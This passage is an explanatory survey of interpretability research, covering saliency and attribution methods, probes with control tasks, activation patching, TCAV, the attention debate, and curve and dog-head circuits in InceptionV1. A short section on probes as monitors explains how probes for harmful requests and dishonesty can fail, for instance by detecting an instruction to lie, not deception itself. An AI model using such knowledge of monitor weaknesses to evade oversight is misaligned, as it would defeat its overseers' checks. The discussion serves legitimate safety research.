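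Changing how the input is encoded can have a similar effect. Suppose one network computes 3x. A second network receives the same inputs with 1 added to each and has a bias of −3 to compensate, so it computes 3x − 3 on the shifted input. An input of 2 becomes 3, and both networks output 6. The gradient is 3 in both cases, but gradient times input gives 6 for the first network and 9 for the second, even though they make the same decision. Integrated gradients also give 6 and 9 if the baseline is 0 for both networks, but they give 6 for both if the second network's baseline is shifted to 1.

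A fragile explanation can still be correct. At x = 1.01 the gradient really is 0. But a person who sees very different heatmaps for two nearly identical photographs with the same label can't treat either heatmap as the reason for the decision. Someone could also exploit this fragility to hide a classifier's reliance on a forbidden feature.

### What the axioms cannot guarantee

Since there was no direct way to check attributions, much of the argument for integrated gradients and SHAP rested on their axioms. Wang and colleagues cautioned that the axioms, though desirable, may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful. For example, when a function has only one input, completeness fixes that input's attribution at F(x) − F(x′), whatever the function does between the two points or around them. The three functions below all equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so any complete method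 gives x a score of 1 in each.

| Function | Complete attribution at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

A positive attribution score therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. If x were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, the applicant couldn't tell from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help.

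Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at questions about a model's behaviour. Such questions include how the output responds to a small change in one input and whether the model uses a spurious feature. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The result holds for any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks.

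The theorem means that users can't tell from the axioms alone when to trust these methods, though the methods may work well on many real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues advised researchers to decide exactly what they want to know about a model, and argued that running it repeatedly on suitable inputs can then be more reliable than a complicated attribution method. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed a heatmap to suspect that the classifier relied on the photographer's tag, but they confirmed it by running the classifier on edited photographs.

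## What information a layer holds and whether the network uses it

Lapuschkin and colleagues could test their explanation by editing photographs because a copyright tag is part of the image. Other properties are not separate parts of the input. For example, whether a word is the subject of its sentence depends on the words around it, so a network that uses this information has to compute it and represent it in some layer. From about 2016, researchers looked for such properties with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about the property, but the rest of the network may not use it.

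Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations a and b, and the network's output is 2a + 0·b. Suppose also that b is 1 for sentences in the past tense and 0 for all others. A probe can then read the tense from b perfectly, but if someone sets b to zero for every sentence, the probe fails and the output stays the same. In a large network, b could affect the output by many routes, so researchers have to test whether its total effect is zero.

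### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained separate probes at many points in an image classifier. For a layer with activations h, a linear probe calculates

softmax(Wh + c),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only W and c, and the network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once.

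The probes predicted the class of the image, which the network was also trained to predict. In ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, a probe on the input was wrong for 99 percent of the test images. The error was 94 percent after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers and 31 percent after the last, and it fell at every block but one.

The network calculates each layer from the one before, so a later layer can't contain more information about the image than an earlier one. If X is the image, Y is a layer, and Z is a later layer calculated from Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures shared information. Alain and Bengio concluded that the layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. The linear probe on the input failed almost every time, even though the pixels contain all the information the network gets about the photograph. A linear probe's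 failure is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

A probe's success also needs to be compared with its success on an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across the layers while the network's weights were still random. They also worried that a probe with too many inputs could memorize its training examples, as Zhang and colleagues' networks had memorized random labels. The first layers of Inception V3 have a few million activations, so they gave the probe only a random subset.

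### A search for syntax trees

An ambitious probe of the period tested for the grammatical structure of whole sentences. Linguists draw this structure as a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" stands next to "was", but the subject of "was" is "chef". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away.

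Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, searched for these distances in BERT and in ELMo, a slightly older language model. Both models represent each word in a sentence as a list of about a thousand numbers that depends on the other words, and neither had ever been given a parse tree. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists for two words, the probe calculates the squared distance

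d(i, j)² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²,

where B is a matrix that picks out and stretches certain directions. Training adjusts B until the squared distances come as close as possible to the number of links between the words in trees drawn by people. The same B has to work for every sentence.

Squared distances suit trees well. For example, three words might form a chain, with one link between the first and second and one between the second and third. Placing them at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives squared distances of 1, 1 and 2, which match the number of links between each pair. The ordinary distance between the first and third points would be about 1.41.

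Hewitt and Manning turned the distances into a tree by joining all the words in a sentence with the shortest possible total length of links. They then counted how many links matched the human parse of sentences from the Wall Street Journal.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word representations before any context is added | 26.8% |
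| The same representations after one layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT (base version), layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT (large version), layer 15 | 82.5% |

The random layer has the same size as ELMo's first layer, so the 17-point difference between them is a fair estimate of what ELMo's training added. The table has no comparable random layer for BERT, which has a different design. Hewitt and Manning also found that B needed only 64 to 128 of the roughly thousand dimensions available, which suggests that syntax occupies a small part of the space.

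Hewitt and Manning had tested a strict hypothesis, that one fixed geometry encodes the distance between every pair of words in a sentence's parse tree, and the result is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. But it doesn't show whether BERT uses that geometry. According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the work, a probe can show only that a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract. The post also describes sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together, as one would expect if BERT used the tree to choose the verb's form. However, nobody had altered the distances to see whether BERT would choose a different form.

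### Control tasks

Hewitt and Manning kept their probe simple because a deep network trained on the same activations would almost certainly have drawn better trees, but partly because of what the probe itself had learned. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired each linguistic task with a meaningless one. In one linguistic task, the probe had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the matching control task, each word in the vocabulary had a fixed random label, so "run" might always be number 12, whether it was a noun or a verb. No language model could have learned these labels in advance, so the probe had to memorize them word by word.

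Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe, a common design, scored 97.3 percent on real grammar, a tenth of a point above the linear probe. But it could also learn an arbitrary code almost perfectly, so that score is weak evidence about ELMo. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, a probe of the same size scored 92.3 percent. It scored 93.0 percent on a control task in which each word always pointed to itself, the first word or the last word. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, was the most popular way to restrain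 probes, but it did not reliably help. Hewitt and Liang suggested comparing a probe not to a thermometer but to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

Control tasks also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, and several earlier papers had reported the same order. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity, which is easier to extract from the first layer and often predicts part of speech. A linear probe on an untrained layer still reached 96.3 percent accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6.

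Control accuracy is an imperfect measure of a probe because it also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the layer. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a method that gets labels by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the faulty assumption that random labels rule out any contribution from the model. Selectivity is best used to choose between probes on the same layer, and even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

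### Erasing and replacing information

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether a network uses the information the probe finds. The paper compared models whose training task required a certain property of a sentence, such as verb tense or whether the subject was singular, with models whose task did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both. A network can evidently carry a good deal of information about a sentence that its task doesn't require, like b in the two-neuron example.

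The direct way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to change the activations and observe the output. Radford and colleagues had done this when they held the sentiment neuron at a fixed value. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) extended the idea to properties spread over many neurons. The method removes the information about a property, such as part of speech, from a word's representation in BERT and passes the remainder to the layer that predicts words. If the predictions get worse, BERT was probably using the property. The paper found that BERT did not necessarily use the properties that were easy to probe for when making its predictions.

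Erasure can also wrongly suggest that the network uses a property. If sentences in the past tense tend to have high values of a, then a also predicts tense, though less reliably than b. To remove every trace of tense, a researcher has to alter a too, and the output will change even though the weight on b is zero. A drop in performance may therefore come from losing something that tends to accompany the property. It may also come from damage unrelated to the property, so a researcher should compare the drop with the effect of removing an equal amount of information at random.

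Activation patching avoids some of this by copying in values from another input. Suppose one sentence gives (a, b) = (3, 1), for an output of 6, and another gives (5, 0), for an output of 10. Copying b from the second sentence into the first gives (3, 0), and the output is still 6. Copying a gives (5, 1), and the output rises to 10. The network produced each value of a and b on one of the two sentences, though the combination (5, 1) may never occur in practice.

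By 2026 researchers were using probes and patching together. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches activations taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, records which patches lead to the right answer, and trains probes to tell the successful activations from the others. Patches from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing the position. To control for this, the paper trains other probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random successful activation above a random failed one. The real probes beat the controls by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another. Because these probes predict the result of an intervention, their accuracy has a clearer meaning than probe accuracy had in 2019.

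### Concept directions

As early as 2017, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) combined a probe with a test of whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted people without machine learning expertise to be able to ask whether, for example, stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras.

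The user runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The concept direction v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the striped pictures.

Up to this point TCAV is an ordinary linear probe. The second part uses the derivatives of the zebra score S with respect to the layer's activations. For each zebra photograph the computer calculates

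∇S · v,

the rate at which the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this number is positive. Any set of pictures yields some direction, even a random one, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This test eliminated a result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

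In the two-neuron network, the derivatives of the output are (2, 0). If the classifier finds the direction (0, 1) for past tense, the product is zero, which correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on b. But if the past-tense examples also happen to have high values of a, the classifier might find (0.6, 0.8). The product would then be 1.2 for every sentence, and TCAV would give past tense the maximum score of 1. Repeating the procedure with new random examples won't help, because the problem is in the concept examples. Concepts can easily mix, as when Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO" and pinstripes came first.

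The score also counts only the sign of each effect, so a tiny effect on every photograph gives the same score as a large one. And it depends on gradients, which can be zero where a ReLU is flat, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew how much each relied on the picture or the caption. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. All four still recognized cabs, so they must have learned to use the picture. For cucumbers, the networks trained on less reliable captions did better on this test. TCAV scores for the "picture" and "caption" concepts followed the same pattern. The test is imperfect because a network that can recognize photographs without captions may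 still use captions when they are present.

They also showed 50 people saliency maps from two of these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People ranked the two correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right.

TCAV suggested a cause for a known error in a medical model. The model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often graded mild cases (level 1) as level 2. For level 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. An ophthalmic expert who saw this result said she would like to tell the model to give that type of aneurysm less importance.

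### The dispute over attention weights

Many language networks used attention, which seemed to show why they made a particular prediction. Such a network gives each word t a list of activations hₜ and a positive weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to one. It calculates the weights anew for each text and bases its prediction on the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text, and readers took the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction.

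Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on ten or so datasets, mainly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. In a simpler network that encoded each word separately, the figures were about 0.67 and 0.77.

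The results from the simpler network suggest why. In a recurrent network, the activations at one word also contain information about the words around it, so a high weight on a position isn't necessarily a high weight on the word there.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the network had given most attention to "waste". They found weights that emphasized "was" instead but still gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They reported that such alternative weights very often existed, and concluded that the original ones shouldn't be presented as the reason for a prediction.

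Different attention weights can give the same prediction if the vector hₜ at every word encodes the verdict on the whole review. Attention averages these vectors using weights αₜ that sum to 1. If the last layer multiplies the average by a list of weights θ, the result is θ · Σ αₜhₜ = Σ αₜ(θ · hₜ). If θ · hₜ is −4.6 at every word, the result is −4.6 for any attention weights, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01.

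Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the altered weights. The parts of a network that calculate attention are trained together with the rest of it, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, and no actual network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might be one valid explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

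Wiegreffe and Pinter tested how much attention mattered by forcing all attention weights to be equal. Performance hardly fell on two sets of news texts, on one of them from 0.964 to 0.960 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Attention did so little there that altering it couldn't show much about whether it explains the network's predictions. On hospital records of diabetes, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It was fairly stable on short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less remarkable.

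Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The second network had to calculate its own attention weights for every text. On the longer film reviews, it scored 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902, despite very different attention. To compare the two sets of weights, they used each set in a simple network that processed each word without its context.

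| Attention weights given to the simple network | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From an adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights were the most useful, so they aren't arbitrary. Like a probe, this test shows that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task, since another network can use it, but it doesn't show that the original network's prediction depended on those words. The adversary's weights may describe the adversary accurately and still be useless to a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. Their defence is stronger for explanations that only need to be plausible.

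Later work mostly treated attention as one clue to combine with others. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words from texts in order of importance to see how soon the model's decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better order than attention alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word and found that they paid almost the same attention to the instruction whether or not they obeyed it. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, which shows where information could flow but not whether the model uses it.

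### Probes as monitors

Probes have meanwhile become practical tools. *LPASS* (2025), which uses them to detect security flaws in computer code, lists other applications, including studying hallucinations (facts invented by a model) and reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Another application is detecting harmful requests, a task on which Google DeepMind's team had tested probes. The old cautions still apply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, repeats that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on features unrelated to its supposed target.

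For some of these purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information. A company that wants to block requests for help with weapons needs only a reliable signal, and b would serve as well as a. The probe's usefulness depends on how often it is wrong on real traffic, and high accuracy on a balanced test set can be misleading. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 95 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests will be harmful.

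To train a probe for dishonesty, researchers need examples in which they know that a model is being dishonest, and the simplest way to get them is to instruct the model to lie. The probe may then learn to detect the instruction, or the style of an invented answer, rather than an intention to deceive. Control tasks can't expose this mistake, because the layer does represent the instruction. Researchers would have to test the probe on models that deceive without being told to, and nobody has labelled examples of the cases that worry them most.

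## How the weights carry out a computation

A probe can find a sentence's grammar in a layer, and a saliency map can highlight a wheel in an image, but neither explains how the network uses its weights to calculate each layer from the one before. Olah began trying to explain this in InceptionV1 in 2018. His OpenAI colleagues Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended the work to larger groups of neurons. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues presented the programme in *Zoom In*.

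Olah and colleagues made three claims, all of which they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of a network, that each corresponds to a direction in a layer (often a single neuron), and that people can understand them. The second was that the weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The researchers compared these with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, of which two were right and the third was badly wrong.

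If universality were false, researchers could still read the circuits in one network, but they would have to start again with the next. The programme would fail without the other two claims. The team's broadest evidence for the claim about features was its own experience. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, its members believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other direction, was understandable. Many researchers doubted this, so the team also tested one small family of neurons as thoroughly as it could.

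### Ten curve detectors and seven arguments

One of InceptionV1's early layers, mixed3b, contains ten neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study this family because curves are easy to draw by computer and lie between straight edges, which researchers already agreed image networks detect, and ears or faces, which they disagreed about. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

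The first piece of evidence comes from feature visualization. Images optimized to activate the neurons show curves, even when the objective rewards variety among the images. This is evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, as well as correlating with their firing.

The second uses photographs. For one of the ten neurons, number 379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's angle, and images with no curve. The pieces that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves at the neuron's angle. The pieces that produced the most negative sums, which ReLU then set to zero, were curves at the wrong angle.

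The neuron is active in 11 percent of cases, usually only weakly. These weak activations were harder to interpret, because many of the images that caused them had no curve that Cammarata could see. The researchers therefore weighted each case by its activation. If a neuron reaches 500 at one position and 5 at a hundred others, the single strong response counts as much as all the weak ones together. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's activity. *Curve Detectors* attributes much of the rest to labelling errors. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, and pictures of what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves that he had missed. That is plausible, but it means that the labels depended partly on the neuron's own response.

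Photographs can also mislead. Many of those that activate the neuron most strongly show clocks, which could suggest that it detects clocks. The researchers ruled this out by examining the neuron's weighted sum and finding that the contributions came from the clock's round edge. Before ReLU, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so each earlier neuron's contribution is exactly its activation times the weight, and the disputes about attribution across many layers don't arise.

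For the third argument, the researchers drew curves by computer and varied the angle and radius. The best drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced some activation when one side ran along the expected curve, but less than rounded shapes did. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes to a curve sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

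In the fourth, they rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. Its activation gradually fell as the next angle's detector became more active, which suggests that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. The family doesn't cover every angle evenly. Neurons that respond to curves at two angles help fill the gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in those gaps that no single neuron represents.

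The other three arguments depend on weights. The fifth is that the weights into the curve detectors implement a sensible method for finding curves. The sixth is that the next-layer neurons that receive large weights from these detectors respond to things with curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors without training by setting all the weights of a small network by hand, using only their understanding of how the trained neurons detect curves. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals do over a range of angles and radii, but coped less well with changes of colour and texture. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and Olah described it in 2021 as the largest anyone had carefully understood.

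The handmade network is the most demanding of the seven tests, because a vague or mistaken account of the method would probably have produced neurons that didn't work. It shows that the method is sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses the same neurons for nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know what many of the smaller weights were for. They concluded that any other kind of image that activates the curve detectors must be rare or activate them only weakly.

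### A 5 × 5 block of weights

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image. Each neuron in it has a small block of weights for each neuron in the previous layer, with one weight for each relative position. If the weight in the upper left corner of the block is positive, the later neuron's activation rises when the earlier neuron is active above and to the left.

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The block that connects a simple curve detector to a full one at the same angle has 5 × 5 weights. The large positive weights in it are themselves arranged in a curve, with zeros and small negative weights around them. This is an invented and tidier version, for a curve like the top of a circle:

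| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Row 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a photograph contains the right curve, and the simple detector has an activation of 1 at each of the five positions along it. The block then contributes 5 × 4 = 20 to the full detector's sum. A straight edge along row 2 activates the simple detector only weakly, perhaps at 0.2 in all five columns. The weight is 4 at three of those positions and −1 at the other two, so the contribution is 3 × 0.2 × 4 − 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 2. In effect, the calculation checks each point along the large curve for a small curve running in the same direction, which Olah and colleagues call a tangent curve.

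The other blocks fit the same explanation. Simple detectors for the opposite curve, like the bottom of a circle, have negative weights all along the arc, so opposite curves reduce the sum. A simple detector at a slightly different angle has its largest weights towards the end of the arc that matches its direction. When two full detectors respond to curves 45 degrees apart, one's blocks look like the other's rotated by 45 degrees. Olah and colleagues call this pattern equivariance. Because of it, someone who understands one of the ten detectors already understands most of the other nine.

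InceptionV1 doesn't contain these blocks in exactly this form. To save computing power, it first compresses the previous layer into fewer channels, applies ReLU, and then uses 5 × 5 weights. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them. Their pictures of the weights are therefore approximate, which is one reason the experiments with photographs and drawings still matter.

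### Dog heads facing left and right

The curve example involves two adjacent layers, but Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that spans four layers and recognizes dog heads. Dogs make up over a hundred of ImageNet's classes. In the first three layers, one group of neurons detects parts of dogs that face left and another detects the same parts facing right. At each step, each group has negative weights to the other. Neurons in the final layer then respond to a head facing either way.

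A small calculation shows what the negative weights achieve. Let L be the evidence for a head facing left and R the evidence for one facing right. If each group subtracts the other's evidence and a later neuron adds the results, that neuron computes

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L).

This is the two-neuron network for |x| again, with x = L − R. A clear view of a head facing left, with L = 5 and R = 1, gives 4. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both directions equally well, with L = R = 4, gives 0. A simpler network that added L and R would give the jumble 8 and the head 6. The connections in InceptionV1 are less exact, and some signals from dog parts bypass the two groups, so Olah and colleagues said only that the circuit has some properties of this kind.

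The positions of the weights also make sense. Some neurons detect a head together with a neck, and their weights from the head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place either way.

The circuit surprised the researchers who discovered it, because they hadn't expected gradient descent to find such an orderly solution when detecting a jumble of features would have been easier. However, there was less evidence for this circuit than for the curve detectors. The researchers had read the weights and looked at the images that activate each neuron, but they left editing the weights to test the circuit for a later article.

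### Evidence for universality

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained to recognize scenes instead of objects. The same four architectures also contained a family of neurons that nobody on the team had expected, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Photographs often have this pattern where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background, so these neurons help find the object's boundary.

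Earlier studies had found that neurons in different networks can have closely correlated activations. Olah and colleagues thought this didn't establish that the networks had learned the same features, since a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would be correlated too. A convincing test would require finding the same feature in many networks and showing that similar weights produce it in each. They hadn't done this, and both of their examples were simple features from early layers, where people already expected networks to be similar.

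Later work on language models suggests that individual neurons rarely match exactly from one network to another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of the same small model trained from five random starting points and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts in the other versions. The matched neurons tended to have clear meanings. Universality could still hold despite the low figure, because it is a claim about features, and two networks could store the same feature in different directions.

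### How much of InceptionV1 the series explained

The researchers expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them. These ten neurons are about 0.1 percent of the roughly 10,000 in InceptionV1. In a later overview, the team sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, about a tenth of the network, into families such as line detectors, fur detectors and colour detectors. But the team had studied some of these neurons for months and others for only a few minutes, and it regarded many of the families as convenient groupings that might not reflect any real division in the network.

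Early layers are also the easiest to study because they have fewer neurons, each only a few steps from the pixels, and their features are simple enough to draw. *Zoom In* says that the team had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". *Curve Detectors* argues that the work required is less discouraging than it looks, because researchers can usually see the main function of a family of neurons at a glance, and months of work on curves only confirmed what they had believed from the start. The argument is weaker for polysemantic neurons, whose first few images may show only one of several meanings.

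### Olah's forecast of readable code

Olah thought that with enough work people could understand a whole network. Hubinger recorded this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he cautioned was his own interpretation of their conversations. Olah compared the task to decompiling, which turns a machine-readable program back into code a person can read. The result might be as long as Linux, which has millions of lines of code, but it would be faithful to the network. He believed this was possible because networks seemed to learn meaningful features, and someone prepared to inspect every neuron could work through them all.

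Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, later made the comparison more exact. A feature corresponds to a variable in a program, a layer's activations to the program's state at one moment, and the weights to the compiled instructions. A picture made by feature visualization is like a descriptive variable name, which helps the reader but proves little by itself. Olah complained that people treat interpretability as either easy or impossible, when it might just be extremely difficult, like the study of cells.

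Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that somewhat more powerful models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. He thought that still more powerful models can represent those concepts properly, which makes them easier to interpret again. His example was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet. He expected interpretability to keep improving until models reached about human level. Beyond that, their concepts might still be precise but would become increasingly foreign to people.

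If he was right, interpretability would get easier as AI systems became more capable, up to the point where safety researchers most needed it. Two well-known experiments from 2018 and 2019 suggested that even ordinary image networks worked in ways people would not recognize.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common belief that image networks recognize objects by putting together edges and parts into whole shapes. They used a program that applies the surface appearance of one picture to the contents of another. It produced 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks then sorted these into 16 categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, and the instructions didn't mention shape or texture. These are the results for answers that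 matched one of the two cues:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognize each cue on its own. The table leaves out answers that matched neither cue, and many of the mixed images were hard for both people and networks.

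The preference for texture seems to come more from the training images than from the design of the networks. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless for classification. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81 percent of the time. On ordinary ImageNet, texture is nearly sufficient. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of any object, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of the photographs.

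The experiment is compatible with InceptionV1 having real curve detectors, because a network can detect curves accurately in an early layer and still rely more on fur and skin in its final decision. But a researcher who found detectors for eyes, snouts and heads might assume that InceptionV1 recognizes a dog by its head, while the experiment suggests that the coat's texture would often matter more.

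Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged the experiment's design because it forces a choice between two cues. They removed shape, texture and colour from images one at a time and measured how much each removal hurt performance. They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape. That fits the circuits research well, since a curve with a radius of 60 pixels is a local shape. It also fits part of Geirhos and colleagues' finding, because local shapes are much smaller than the outline of a whole cat.

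### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The other challenge came from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these alterations exploit patterns that people can't see but that do help to classify photographs. Most researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the networks.

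"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) defines a feature f as useful if it tends to agree with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1, so that the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every image. For example, suppose f(x) is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the adversary can shift its value by 0.02. The average falls from 1 to 0.98, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern with values of 0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats classifies them just as well, but the same shift reverses its sign. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature.

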